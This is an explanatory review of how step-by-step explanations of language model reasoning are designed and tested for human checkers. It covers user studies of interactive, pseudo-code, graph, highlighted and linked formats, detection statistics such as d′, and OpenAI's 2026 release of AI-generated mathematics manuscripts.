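# Step-by-step explanations of AI reasoning for human checkers: designs and user studies

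## What a step-level explanation is and how its usefulness is measured

A step-level explanation is a language model's reasoning divided into steps that a reader can check one at a time. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write out these steps on the way to an answer. Designers present them as numbered lines, graphs, or text with the relevant facts highlighted, or add warnings to steps that look doubtful. The explanation is meant to help someone who did not do the reasoning decide whether to accept the result. Researchers measure its usefulness by giving people right and wrong solutions and counting how often they can tell which is which.

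Mathematicians met the problem on a large scale on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 families of related results. An unreleased model produced most of the manuscripts. They came out of an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and OpenAI warned that some results without a formal proof could contain issues. A formal proof here is one written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. About 42% of the main results had one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and a person has to check the rest by reading the argument.

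OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, a day after releasing them, because a sign error broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It revised fourteen more. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recounts that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it.

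When a written proof comes with a Lean version, the computer checks only the Lean code, so anyone who wants to rely on the written proof still has to read and check it. In September, OpenAI supplied a Lean proof with its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes how a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a valid solution.

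### Kinds of explanation

People use "a model's reasoning" to mean several different things, and a small problem can show the differences. A printer prints 12 pages a minute. It runs for 5 minutes, jams for 2, then runs for 3 more. How many pages does it print? The answer is 96.

| Kind | What a reader might see | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | It runs for 5 minutes and then for 3, which makes 8. 8 × 12 = 96. | The model writes intermediate steps in ordinary language before its answer. |
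| Reasoning trace | 5 + 2 + 3 = 10 minutes, so 120 pages. Wait, a jammed printer prints nothing. 8 minutes, 96 pages. Check: 60 before the jam, 36 after. Yes, 96. | A model trained to reason before answering writes a raw and often long chain of thought. |
| Summary | Worked out the running time and multiplied by the printing speed. | A person or a model condenses the reasoning. |
| Post-hoc explanation | The answer is 96 because the printer runs for 8 minutes at 12 pages a minute. | The model writes a justification after it has settled on the answer. |
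| Step-level explanation | Step 1: the jam does not count, so the running time is 5 + 3 = 8 minutes. Step 2: 8 minutes (from step 1) × 12 pages = 96 pages. | A designer, or the model under instruction, divides the reasoning into units to judge one by one. |

A post-hoc explanation can match a chain of thought word for word. What differs is the order of events, which a reader cannot see on the screen: the justification came too late to contribute to the answer. (Coming first is no guarantee, since a chain of thought can also misrepresent what determined the answer.)

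A worse defect for a checker is that the summary in the table fits the wrong answer just as well, because it leaves out the one decision that mattered, whether to count the jam as running time. A model that counted the jam, multiplied 10 by 12 and answered 120 would also have worked out a running time and multiplied it by the printing speed.

Papers use these terms differently. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) uses "reasoning trace" for intermediate text of any length that a model produces before its answer, and "reasoning representation" for the form in which the user sees it. The second term is useful because the same reasoning can be shown in many layouts. The table defines "reasoning trace" more narrowly because the long traces of reasoning models, which explore several routes and reverse earlier decisions, are much harder to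 read than a tidy chain of thought. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for traces that run from dozens of steps to more than a hundred.

Designers also choose how large a step should be. Chen and colleagues treat each sentence of a trace as a step, and then have to set aside sentences that contain nothing to check, such as "Let us consider this approach". Larger steps give the reader fewer judgments to make, but a step can look right as a whole and still contain an error. In the printer problem, "the running time is 8 minutes" is quicker to read than a step that also states why the jam doesn't count, but it leaves the reader to work out the reason.

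Current products often show users something closer to the summary than to anything else in the table. According to Chen and colleagues, interfaces such as ChatGPT often summarize the intermediate steps or selectively hide them, which removes context that a checker needs. They add that because mainstream products hide the steps, ordinary users have no established way of inspecting them, so the researchers had to recruit experienced users to study how people do it. Similarly, OpenAI's mathematical release included abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families, so for most results a reader has the finished manuscript but can't see how the model got there.

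### When checking pays

Someone who receives an answer from a model can accept it unread, check the explanation, or solve the problem again. Checking is worthwhile only if it takes less effort than solving again, because for the same effort a fresh solution gives the person an independent answer. A sudoku takes perhaps half an hour to solve but only a minute or two to check, so checking is clearly worthwhile. In the printer problem, a reader who understands the question well enough to judge the steps has more or less done the sum already, so no layout of the explanation will save her any effort.

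A proof is usually easier to follow than to find, so research mathematics, like the sudoku, should be easier to check than to solve. Whether it is depends on how the proof is written and who is reading it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) acknowledges that the correctness of an earlier batch of attempts at research-level problems was hard to establish without expert review.

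Lim and colleagues take the two parts of this account from separate earlier papers. Explanations help only when users can actually verify the answer (Fok and Weld, *In Search of Verifiability*, 2024), and users verify only when the effort is low enough (Vasconcelos and colleagues, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2023). An explanation can meet one condition and fail the other. For example, a hundred-step trace may contain everything needed to expose a mistake but be too long for users to read, and a two-line justification may be easy to read but give them nothing to check.

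An example from Chen and colleagues shows how much the kind of step matters. A model is asked how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. Its reasoning gives the launch year as 1992, then subtracts. Anyone can check the subtraction on the spot, but a reader has to know the launch year or look it up to notice that 1992 is wrong (Hubble was launched in 1990). Dividing the reasoning into steps shows which claim needs to be looked up, but doesn't make that any easier.

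Checking a model's answers saves time over accepting them unchecked if it takes less than p × D × L minutes per answer, where p is the share of answers that are wrong, D is the share of wrong answers the checker catches, and L is the number of minutes she loses later for each one she misses. This rough estimate assumes that false alarms take no time. If one answer in five is wrong, she catches three-quarters of the errors, and each miss loses her an hour, the limit is 0.2 × 0.75 × 60 = 9 minutes. If the model improves until only one answer in fifty is wrong, the limit falls to 54 seconds. An explanation that was worth reading last year may therefore not be worth reading now, even though each remaining error does as much damage as before.

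Dividing reasoning into steps could make it easier to check. A reader can judge one inference against its premises without holding the whole solution in her head, stop at the first wrong step, or go straight to the place where she expects trouble. How much this helps depends on what made checking hard. Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users, who complained that traces were too long and that they could not follow conclusions back to their premises. For factual claims, they fell back on web searches and their own knowledge. Dividing and linking the steps helps readers trace conclusions to their premises, but it may do little about the length, and readers still have to look up the facts.

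### Detection, false alarms and sensitivity

Developers of reasoning methods have rarely asked whether people can check the output. Lim and colleagues list 25 methods with the criteria that earlier work applied to them, and nearly every entry includes task accuracy, which is how often the model gets the answer right. Because task accuracy measures the model, researchers who want to measure how much an explanation helps checkers need human participants and a set of solutions whose correctness they already know.

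If 20 of 100 solutions are wrong, a checker who accepts all 100 is right 80 times but detects no wrong solutions. A second checker who marks 15 of the 20 wrong solutions and 8 of the 80 correct ones as wrong is right 15 + 72 = 87 times. The seven-point gap in their scores badly understates the difference in how well they detect wrong solutions.

Separate rates describe her performance better. The detection rate is the share of wrong solutions that a checker marks as wrong. She caught 15 of 20, or 75%. A false acceptance is a wrong solution marked as correct, and she made 5, a rate of 25%. A false alarm is a correct solution marked as wrong, and she raised 8 in 80, a rate of 10%. Of the 77 solutions she accepted, 5 (about 6%) were wrong, compared with 20% for the colleague who accepted everything.

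Two rates are awkward to compare across formats, because anybody can raise the detection rate by becoming more suspicious. Psychologists combine them into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. z(0.5) is 0, higher proportions give positive values, and lower ones give negative values. For the second checker, z(0.75) = 0.674 and z(0.10) = −1.282, so d′ = 0.674 + 1.282 = 1.96. A person who marks solutions as wrong regardless of whether they are wrong does so at the same rate for wrong and correct solutions, which gives a d′ of 0. Some invented checkers, all working on the same 100 solutions, show how the measures can differ.

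| Checker | Wrong solutions caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) | Score | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 80% | no value |
| Careful | 15 | 8 | 87% | 1.96 |
| Suspicious | 18 | 20 | 78% | 1.96 |
| Trusting | 10 | 4 | 86% | 1.64 |
| Marks one in ten at random | 2 | 8 | 74% | 0 |

The suspicious checker tells right from wrong exactly as well as the careful one. She sets her threshold lower, catches three more errors and pays with twelve more false alarms, and on plain accuracy she does worse than the person who never looked. Which of them one would want to employ depends on what a missed error costs. (For the checker who accepts everything the formula breaks down, since z(0) is minus infinity. Analysts usually get round this by nudging rates of exactly 0 or 1 slightly inward.)

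An explanation can produce the pattern in the trusting row. Suppose a new layout turns careful checkers into trusting ones. They now accept 86 solutions instead of 77 and reject fewer correct ones, but their false acceptances rise from 5 to 10 and d′ falls. A researcher who measured only acceptance would report a success. Researchers can tell whether an explanation informs checkers or just persuades them only if the test set includes wrong solutions.

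Accuracy also depends on the share of solutions that are wrong. If the careful checker still catches 75% of wrong solutions and rejects 10% of correct ones, but only 5 of the 100 solutions are wrong, she would score about 89%, while blind acceptance would score 95%. If 50 were wrong, she would score about 83% and blind acceptance 50%. Her ability is the same in both cases, so comparing accuracy figures from two studies means little unless the share of wrong solutions was similar.

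In error localization, the checker has to name the step where the error occurs as well as judge whether the solution is correct. This makes it harder to succeed by guessing, especially when the solution is long. The solutions in Lim and colleagues' pool average just under four steps, so a person who guesses will pick the right step about a quarter of the time. In a trace of a hundred steps, a guess will be right about one time in a hundred.

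Appropriate reliance means accepting an answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. It can differ from error detection, since a user may spot a slip in the working, judge correctly that it doesn't affect the result, and accept the answer. Researchers usually measure trust and perceived usefulness through self-reported ratings, in which participants pick a number, say from 1 to 7, to express how much they trust an answer or how helpful they found its explanation. A high rating shows that a participant liked the format, but it isn't evidence that she caught any errors with it.

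Two designs recur in the experiments. In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one format and researchers compare the groups. This requires many participants because groups differ in skill by chance. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees several formats and researchers compare that person's results across them. Practice or tiredness from earlier formats can affect results on later ones, so researchers shuffle the order.

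Many experiments also depend on injected errors, which are mistakes that researchers put into correct solutions so that they know where each one is. In the printer problem, for example, a researcher could change "8 minutes" to "10 minutes" and carry the mistake through to an answer of 120 pages. Lim and colleagues chose this method because errors that models make on their own are hard to control across formats, and they checked by hand that each altered solution contained exactly one error. Injected errors make localization easy to score. Outside the laboratory, however, checkers often don't know how many errors there are, and an error can spread beyond one solution, as the sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts did.

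## Interactive steps, pseudo-code and graphs for arithmetic problems

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether people catch more mistakes in arithmetic when they can step through a solution on screen instead of reading it as plain text. The study used three interactive formats: text shown one step at a time (iCoT), pseudo-code that writes each step as a line of a simple program (iPoT), and a graph that draws the quantities as boxes joined by arrows (iGraph). People who used any of the three judged more solutions correctly than people who read an ordinary chain of thought, and those with the graph did best. However, nine of every ten solutions were wrong, which makes the accuracy figures hard to interpret.

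### One solution in four layouts

If a model writes a text, a program and a graph for the same problem separately, it will probably produce three different solutions, and any difference in how well people check them might come from the wording rather than the format. Zhou and colleagues therefore separated the content from the layout. In the first stage, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet labels the parts of a problem and its solution. In the second stage, a model generates a web page from the labelled solution and a fixed template for one of the formats.

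The problems come from GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school word problems. In one of them, a bathroom has 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length, and the question is how many square feet it covers. The answer is 50. Suppose that a researcher wants an error in step 4, where the solution converts the length from inches to feet, and has it divide by 10 instead of 12. The labels would then hold something like this:

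| Label | Content |
|---|---|
| Fact | There are 20 tiles along the length, and each is 6 inches long |
| Step | Convert the length from inches to feet |
| Formula | Length in inches ÷ 10 |
| Calculation | 120 ÷ 10 = 12 |
| Variable | Length in feet = 12 |
| Wrong step | Step 4 |
| Output | 60 square feet |

Because the error enters at this stage, all four layouts should contain the same mistake in the same step, which the wrong-step label identifies. But a language model fills in the template in the second stage, and it could alter something. Zhou and colleagues describe no manual check of the finished pages, whereas Lim and colleagues checked their altered solutions by hand.

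The project page for *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* has correct solutions to the tile problem in the interactive formats. The versions below follow those layouts but include the invented error in step 4. In plain text, the solution is a column of numbered steps:

> **Step 1.** Calculate the width in inches. 10 × 6 = 60 inches.
>
> **Step 2.** Convert the width to feet. 60 ÷ 12 = 5 feet.
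>
> **Step 3.** Calculate the length in inches. 20 × 6 = 120 inches.
>
> **Step 4.** Convert the length to feet. 120 ÷ 10 = 12 feet.
>
> **Step 5.** Multiply the length by the width. 12 × 5 = 60 square feet.

Interactive text puts the problem and a short summary on the left and a single step on the right. Buttons move the reader forward and back:

```
PROBLEM                            STEP 4
A bathroom has 10 6-inch tiles     Convert the length to feet:
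along its width and 20 ...
                                   length in inches ÷ 10
SUMMARY                            = 120 ÷ 10
Width:  10 tiles × 6 inches        = 12 feet
Length: 20 tiles × 6 inches
Goal:   area in square feet        [ Back ]  [ Play ]  [ Next ]
```

Pseudo-code gives each quantity a name and computes it on its own line, while a panel beside the code keeps track of the current values:

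```
width_tiles   = 10
length_tiles  = 20
tile_size     = 6                           # inches

width_inches  = width_tiles × tile_size     # 60
length_inches = length_tiles × tile_size    # 120

width_feet    = width_inches / 12           # 5
length_feet   = length_inches / 10          # 12

area          = width_feet × length_feet    # 60
```

The graph runs from left to right, with the operations on the arrows:

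```
Width 60 in   ──÷12──>  Width 5 ft    ──┐

×──>  Area 60 sq ft
Length 120 in ──÷10──>  Length 12 ft  ──┘
```

The graph shows the two conversions one above the other, so a reader who has forgotten how many inches make a foot can still notice that one divides by 12 and the other by 10. This is almost as easy to notice in pseudo-code, where the conversions are on adjacent lines. In plain text they are two steps apart, and in interactive text the reader has to remember the first conversion or click back to it. If both conversions divided by 10, the reader would need to know that a foot is 12 inches to catch the error in any of these layouts.

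Unlike the plain version, all three interactive formats have two panels, which keep the problem in view, and include the summary. They also show each variable in its own colour throughout, an idea that Zhou and colleagues took from earlier work on highlighting the facts behind each step. Interactive text and the graph reveal their steps one at a time.

### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues injected nine types of error from a classification in earlier research on error detection. They name the types without defining them, so the examples here are guesses at how each might look in the tile problem.

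| Error type | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Calculation | 10 × 6 = 50 |
| Counting | The solution counts 19 tiles along the length |
| Context value | The solution uses 8-inch tiles |
| Contradictory step | The width is 5 feet in step 2 and 6 feet in step 5 |
| Missing step | The solution never converts to feet and gives 7,200 |
| Hallucination | The solution subtracts the area of a bathtub that the problem doesn't mention |
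| Unit conversion | A foot has 10 inches |
| Operator | The solution adds the width and length instead of multiplying them |
| Formula confusion | The solution calculates the perimeter |

The error types overlap, so a solution that never converts to feet could equally be classed as having a missing step or a unit error. The researchers took 50 problems for each type, all with solutions of four to seven steps, and then added 50 correct solutions. This gave them 500 solutions, or 2,000 web pages in the four formats.

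The researchers recruited 129 undergraduates at two American universities through class announcements. All had taken at least one mathematics course beyond high school. Each participant was randomly assigned one format and judged ten solutions in a classroom with no time limit. Participants had to type in which step was wrong in every solution they marked as incorrect, and they could not return to earlier answers. The researchers excluded four people with unusually short or long completion times, which left 125, or about 31 per format.

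| Format | Accuracy | Effect size (r) | Correct step named | Mean time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | – | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 0.32 | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 0.38 | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 0.51 | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Plain-text readers judged an average of 7.35 out of ten solutions correctly, and graph readers 8.56. Zhou and colleagues compared each interactive group with the plain-text group using a Mann–Whitney test, which counts how often the plain-text reader scored higher across all pairs of one person from each group, with ties counting as half. All three interactive groups were significantly more accurate than the plain-text group after correction for multiple comparisons, though interactive text only narrowly so (p = 0.047, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The result for the graph was stronger (p =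 0.003). The three interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another.

The paper does not define r, but the reported numbers roughly fit a common measure, the rank-biserial correlation, if each group had about thirty people. If r is that measure, a value of 0.51 means that graph readers beat plain-text readers in about 75% of all possible pairs, counting ties as half. The figure is about 69% for pseudo-code and 66% for interactive text, and it would be 50% if the format made no difference.

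The evidence on speed is much weaker. Graph readers were about seven seconds faster than plain-text readers, but times varied so much (standard deviations were around 40 seconds) that no two formats differed significantly. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this in their results but still report faster validation in the abstract and advertise "10.5% faster verification" on the project page.

Participants also rated their format on a seven-point scale. The graph got the highest ratings for understanding the solution, finding errors and overall satisfaction, and pseudo-code got the highest for engagement. Interactive text scored highest on whether participants would choose the format for studying mathematics, although it had the lowest accuracy of the three interactive formats. That difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Plain text came last on both satisfaction and future use.

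These ratings are weaker evidence of preference than they seem. Zhou and colleagues conclude that users prefer the interactive formats, but each participant saw only one format and could not compare it with the others. For example, a participant who said she would choose pseudo-code for studying may never have seen the graph.

The researchers also asked the interactive groups to rate individual features and report the share of ratings that were neutral or positive. For the two panels, the summary and the colours, this share was 85% among graph readers and somewhat lower in the other groups. The groups differed most on showing one step at a time, with 97% for the graph, 82% for interactive text and 57% for pseudo-code. The pseudo-code did not unfold one step at a time, so its users may have been rating a feature that their format mostly lacked.

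### Nine wrong solutions out of ten

A participant who marked every solution as incorrect without reading any would have scored 90%, higher than every group's average. Nine of the ten solutions contained errors because Zhou and colleagues showed each person one example of each of the nine error types. They wanted to find out whether some kinds of error are easier to catch in some formats.

As a result, the accuracy figures are weak evidence of whether people could tell right from wrong. The abstract calls them error detection rates, but they are accuracy over all ten solutions, including the correct one. The detection rate depends on how often people accepted that solution. Plain-text readers caught about 71% of the errors if they all accepted it, and about 82% if they all rejected it. The same calculation gives 84% to 95% for the graph. These two ranges don't overlap, so graph readers must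 have caught a larger share of the wrong solutions. The ranges for interactive text (78% to 90%) and pseudo-code (81% to 92%) do overlap with the range for plain text, so accuracy alone can't show whether readers of those formats also caught more.

A group could still catch more errors just by being more suspicious. Suppose one invented group catches 72% of wrong solutions and raises false alarms on 13% of correct ones, while another catches 87% and raises false alarms on 27%. Both are about equally good at telling right from wrong (d′ ≈ 1.7). If nine in ten solutions are wrong, the first group scores 73.5% and the second 85.6%, exactly matching the plain-text and graph groups. If one in ten were wrong, the first would score about 86% and the second about 74%.

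The whole gain in accuracy could in principle come from participants becoming more suspicious and rejecting more solutions, whether correct or not. Ruling this out requires a good estimate of the false-alarm rate, the share of correct solutions that people reject. But each participant judged only one correct solution, so there are only about 31 such judgments for each format. If 6 of 31 people wrongly rejected the correct solution, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 36%.

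Error localization is better evidence, because a participant who rejected everything and guessed the step would be right at most about a quarter of the time. Plain-text readers named the right step 66.1% of the time and graph readers 85.2%, so graph readers failed less than half as often. All three interactive formats also beat plain text significantly on this measure.

Suspicion might still contribute a little to the gain. A reader with a vague doubt about step 4 might accept the step in one format and correctly report it as wrong in another. But it is hard to see how this could add 19 points in solutions this short, so the graph readers probably did find more of the errors. Localization can't measure whether they also raised more false alarms, since a correct solution has no wrong step to name.

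### Errors in the reported statistics

Mistakes in the paper make its exact figures less reliable. Before comparing formats in pairs, Zhou and colleagues ran a Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether several groups differ at all. They report the same result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for accuracy, localization and time. Three different measurements would almost never give the same value to two decimal places, so at least two were probably copied by mistake.

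The value is least believable for time, of the three measures, because the group averages are close together relative to the spread. It is more plausible for accuracy, where the paired comparisons show differences of about the right size. One of the Mann–Whitney results for localization is U = 300.8, which is impossible because U counts pairs, with ties as halves, and must be a whole number or end in .5. The paper also reports 2,000 web pages in total but 300 for each of four formats, which makes only 1,200.

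None of this means the averages are wrong. The differences between plain text and the graph are large enough that a small error in the test probably wouldn't remove them. The result for interactive text has less margin, because its p-values for accuracy and localization were 0.047 and 0.045.

Zhou and colleagues also found no significant difference between the formats for any of the nine error types. They take this as a sign that the benefit is general, since participants were somewhat more accurate with the interactive formats for most types. But each participant saw only one example of each type, so these comparisons again rest on about 31 judgments per format. With so few judgments, a real difference as large as the overall one between plain text and the graph would reach significance only about one time in five. The experiment therefore could not have shown, for example, that the graph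 helps with unit errors but not with missing steps, even if that were true.

### Which feature helped

The interactive versions differed from plain text in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show which changes helped. In the tile problem, for example, the summary beside the step lists 6 inches, which might help a checker notice that the step uses 8-inch tiles. A static page could easily include the same summary.

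The features that the interactive formats share may matter more than the choice between text, code and graph. All three formats beat plain text, but none significantly beat another. Pseudo-code improved accuracy about as much as the others without revealing the solution one step at a time, so that feature is probably not essential. This is weak evidence, because with groups of about 31 the study could easily have missed a real advantage of the graph. To separate the effects of the features, researchers would have to add them one at a time, starting with plain text that has the summary and colours but no buttons. They could also check whether people who stepped back and forth caught more errors. Zhou and colleagues recorded every click but do not report this analysis.

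Another possibility is that the interactive formats made people pay attention. The plain-text readers failed to name a third of the wrong steps, probably because they skimmed. The arithmetic is unlikely to have been too hard for them, since the participants had studied mathematics beyond high school and the problems were meant for children. Clicking through a solution or following arrows may have slowed the other participants down at the right moments, although they took no longer overall. If so, the benefit might fade once the format becomes familiar, but ten solutions in one sitting are too few to find out.

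Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch between the participants and the problems. They reply that they are studying checking rather than solving, and compare the participants to programmers reviewing someone else's code. This is a fair reason to use people who understand the material. However, the participants spent about a minute on each solution, and many undergraduates could work out the area of the bathroom that quickly. The study had no group that saw only the problem and the final answer, so it can't show whether any of the explanations helped participants more than solving the problem themselves would have.

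The solutions were also much shorter than the ones that motivated the work. Zhou and colleagues begin by complaining that models now write thousands of tokens (word fragments) of reasoning for a single question, in one long block of text. Their plain-text condition was a tidy list of four to seven steps with the formulas set out. This made it a demanding baseline in one respect, because the interactive formats had to beat text that was already organized. However, a graph that fits on one screen with five steps might be unreadable with a hundred.

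They expect the designs to work for other tasks, such as checking spreadsheets or medical diagnoses. Spreadsheets seem more promising, because they also consist of named quantities and operations that a reader can trace. In a diagnosis, the doubtful step is often a claim about the patient or about medicine, which a reader has to look up, like the launch year of the Hubble telescope. Even for reasoning problems, the designs may not be better than plain text, since plain chain of thought did best in the comparison of six layouts discussed later.

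## Highlighting the facts that each step uses

Zhou and colleagues took their colour-coding from Highlighted Chain of Thought (HoT). A model marks the important facts in a question and repeats each mark wherever its reasoning uses that fact, so that a fact and its later uses share a colour on screen. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) gave students the same solutions with and without the colours. Students who saw the colours worked about a quarter faster but caught only 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% for students who read the plain text.

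### From tags to colours

The model copies the question and wraps each key fact in a numbered tag. It then writes its reasoning and puts each fact's tag around any phrase that uses that fact. A short program turns each number into a background colour. The prompt contains eight tagged examples and a brief instruction to follow their format.

When preparing the examples, Nguyen and colleagues counted a phrase as a key fact if nobody could answer the question without it. They tagged fifteen examples by hand, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o imitate these to produce eight examples for each collection of problems. When the model answers a new question, it selects which phrases to tag.

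Here is a shortened version of a problem from the study, with a correct answer and with tags where the rule would put them:

```
QUESTION
Arash needs money for a festival that costs <fact1>420</fact1>.
He has <fact2>90</fact2>, and a youth club will pay
<fact3>a fifth of the cost</fact3>. How much is he missing?
```

ANSWER
The club pays <fact3>a fifth</fact3> of <fact1>420</fact1>, which is 84.
With his own <fact2>90</fact2>, Arash has 84 + 90 = 174.
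He is missing <fact1>420</fact1> − 174 = 246.
```

The reader sees colours instead of tags. For example, 420 might be yellow, 90 blue and the club's fifth green, in both the question and the answer. Each step here is sound. One of the models in the study answered 330 instead, with reasoning that went roughly like this:

```
ANSWER
The club pays <fact3>a fifth</fact3> of <fact1>420</fact1>, which is 84.
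Arash has <fact2>90</fact2>, so he is missing
<fact1>420</fact1> − <fact2>90</fact2> = 330.
```

The colours are all still correct, since the festival does cost 420 and Arash does have 90. But the model calculates the club's contribution of 84 and then doesn't subtract it. The colours can't show this error because 84 isn't in the question and so has no colour. If the model had written 80 instead of 90, a reader could have quickly spotted the mismatch.

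A highlight shows where a fact came from, but the reader still has to think about what the facts mean to judge whether the step follows. *VeriCoT* (2025) describes a tool for this kind of check. It translates a chain of thought into formal logic, writes out the premises and checks that the steps are consistent with them.

### What the students accepted

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 63 undergraduate and graduate students and assigned each one to read answers in either highlighted or plain text. Each student judged ten answers from a pool of 120, with two minutes per answer and no scratch paper. Half of the answers were to grade-school arithmetic problems and half were to questions about a short passage, and half of each set were wrong. The models had made these mistakes themselves, which is more realistic than adding errors on purpose.

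| | Highlighted | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers caught | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| Mean time per answer | 47.3 s | 62.4 s |
| d′, calculated from these averages | 1.14 | 1.39 |

Highlighting made students more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, and false acceptances rose from 28% to 45%. The fall in d′ suggests they also became somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, although d′ is only a rough guide when calculated from group averages.

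The evidence that highlights lower scores on wrong answers is stronger than the evidence that they raise scores on correct ones. Nguyen and colleagues give no significance test, but they report how much the scores varied. If those figures are standard deviations across students and the two groups were about the same size, a drop of 17 points on wrong answers would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. The gain of 6 points on correct answers is smaller than the typical chance difference between groups like these. In the abstract, they nevertheless report that highlights help people recognize when a model is right.

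The researchers recorded a rejection whenever a student ran out of time, which could have exaggerated the harm. Plain-text readers were slower and probably ran out of time more often, so they would have got credit for catching some errors they never found. But this can't easily explain the whole gap. To explain it all, nearly four in ten of their answers would have had to time out. If timeouts were equally common with correct answers, these readers would have accepted only about half of those, but they accepted 79%.

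Four of the wrong answers that highlighted readers accepted appear in the paper:

| Problem | Model's answer | Correct answer | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much money is Arash missing? | 330 | 246 | Leaves out the club's share |
| How long does fog take to cross 85 miles, at 241 minutes for every 5 miles? | 4,100 minutes | 4,097 minutes | Multiplies 17 by 241 wrongly |
| How many field goals did a kicker score in the fourth quarter? | 2 | 3 | Misses the last kick and doesn't highlight it |
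| In how many regions did an uprising start? | 6 | 3 | Counts regions it spread to later |

None of these mistakes is a miscopied fact. In the football problem, the colours may have made things worse by drawing attention to two kicks and away from the third. In the other problems, students probably relied on matching colours, which is quick and feels like checking, and spent less time on the reasoning. This is a guess, because the study didn't record where they looked. Nguyen and colleagues warn that highlighting may create a false sense of reliability and that users should not treat it as proof.

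### Does it help overall?

In the study's evenly split pool, plain-text readers judged about 75.5% of answers correctly and highlighted readers 69.7%. Nguyen and colleagues object that this average is misleading, because models are usually right. They estimate a checker's accuracy on other collections of problems with this formula:

accuracy = M × C + (1 − M) × W

M is the share of answers the model gets right, C is the share of correct answers that people accept, and W is the share of wrong answers that they catch. Highlighting does better by an average of 3.3 points. For the same set of answers, it does better whenever the model is right more than about 75% of the time.

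Part of the estimated gain comes from the model. Asking for tags also made the models more accurate, perhaps because it kept them from overlooking facts in the question. On four collections of arithmetic problems, the average error rate of five models from 2024 fell from about 12.5% to 9.8%. A checker therefore has fewer errors to catch, but at the rates in the student study she would still miss more of them:

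| Per 100 arithmetic answers | Highlighted | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from the model | 9.8 | 12.5 |
| Wrong answers the checker accepts | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Judgments the checker gets right | 81.6 | 78.0 |

The higher score in the last row comes from rejecting fewer correct answers. Someone who accepted every highlighted answer without reading it would score 90. Highlighting did worse at stopping errors, even after allowing for the better model. To make up for this, the tags would have to cut the model's errors by nearly 40%.

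### Links to a table of data

In HoT, the model writes both the fact and its tag, and could get either wrong. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) presents SymGen, a system that writes reports from a table, such as a summary of a basketball game from its statistics. Where an ordinary model would write "30", the model in SymGen writes the name of a field in the table, and a program copies in the value. Readers who hover over the number see which field it came from.

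The program can't miscopy a value, but the model can name the wrong field. Three of the researchers checked the references in 20 game summaries by hand and judged more than 99% of them correct for both models they tested.

SymGen can also have the program do calculations. This would have got 17 × 241 right in the fog problem, but it would not have prevented the mistake in 420 − 90 = 330, where the arithmetic is correct and the choice of what to subtract is wrong. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues saw a similar failure when a model comparing companies' finances referred to the correct figures but named the wrong company as having the largest.

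The researchers tested the links on 60 people recruited online. Each person judged four game summaries, two with links and two without. In about half of the summaries, the researchers had introduced one error by replacing a number with another from the table that differed by no more than 2. With links, people took 1.98 minutes per summary instead of 2.50, about 20% less. They found errors equally often either way. They felt slightly more confident with the links, and 83% agreed that the links made the task easier.

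Accuracy didn't improve, which is a little disappointing because a link could expose these errors. In a practice example, the text says that Stephen Curry scored 38 points, but hovering over the 38 shows that it is his team's three-point percentage. But the links saved time, and unlike the colours in HoT, they didn't lead people to miss more errors.

### When a source is enough

Links can help much more if the error is a disagreement with the source, because the reader only has to compare two passages and the link identifies them. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, gave 20 people medical notes with summaries by GPT-4, some of which contained false or unsupported claims. Hovering over a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. For example, one summary mentions tests to monitor a patient's blood pressure, while the linked passage says that the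 blood pressure is stable and that treatment should continue. People answered questions about the faulty summaries correctly 70% of the time with links and 12.5% without. They were also faster with links, taking 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9.

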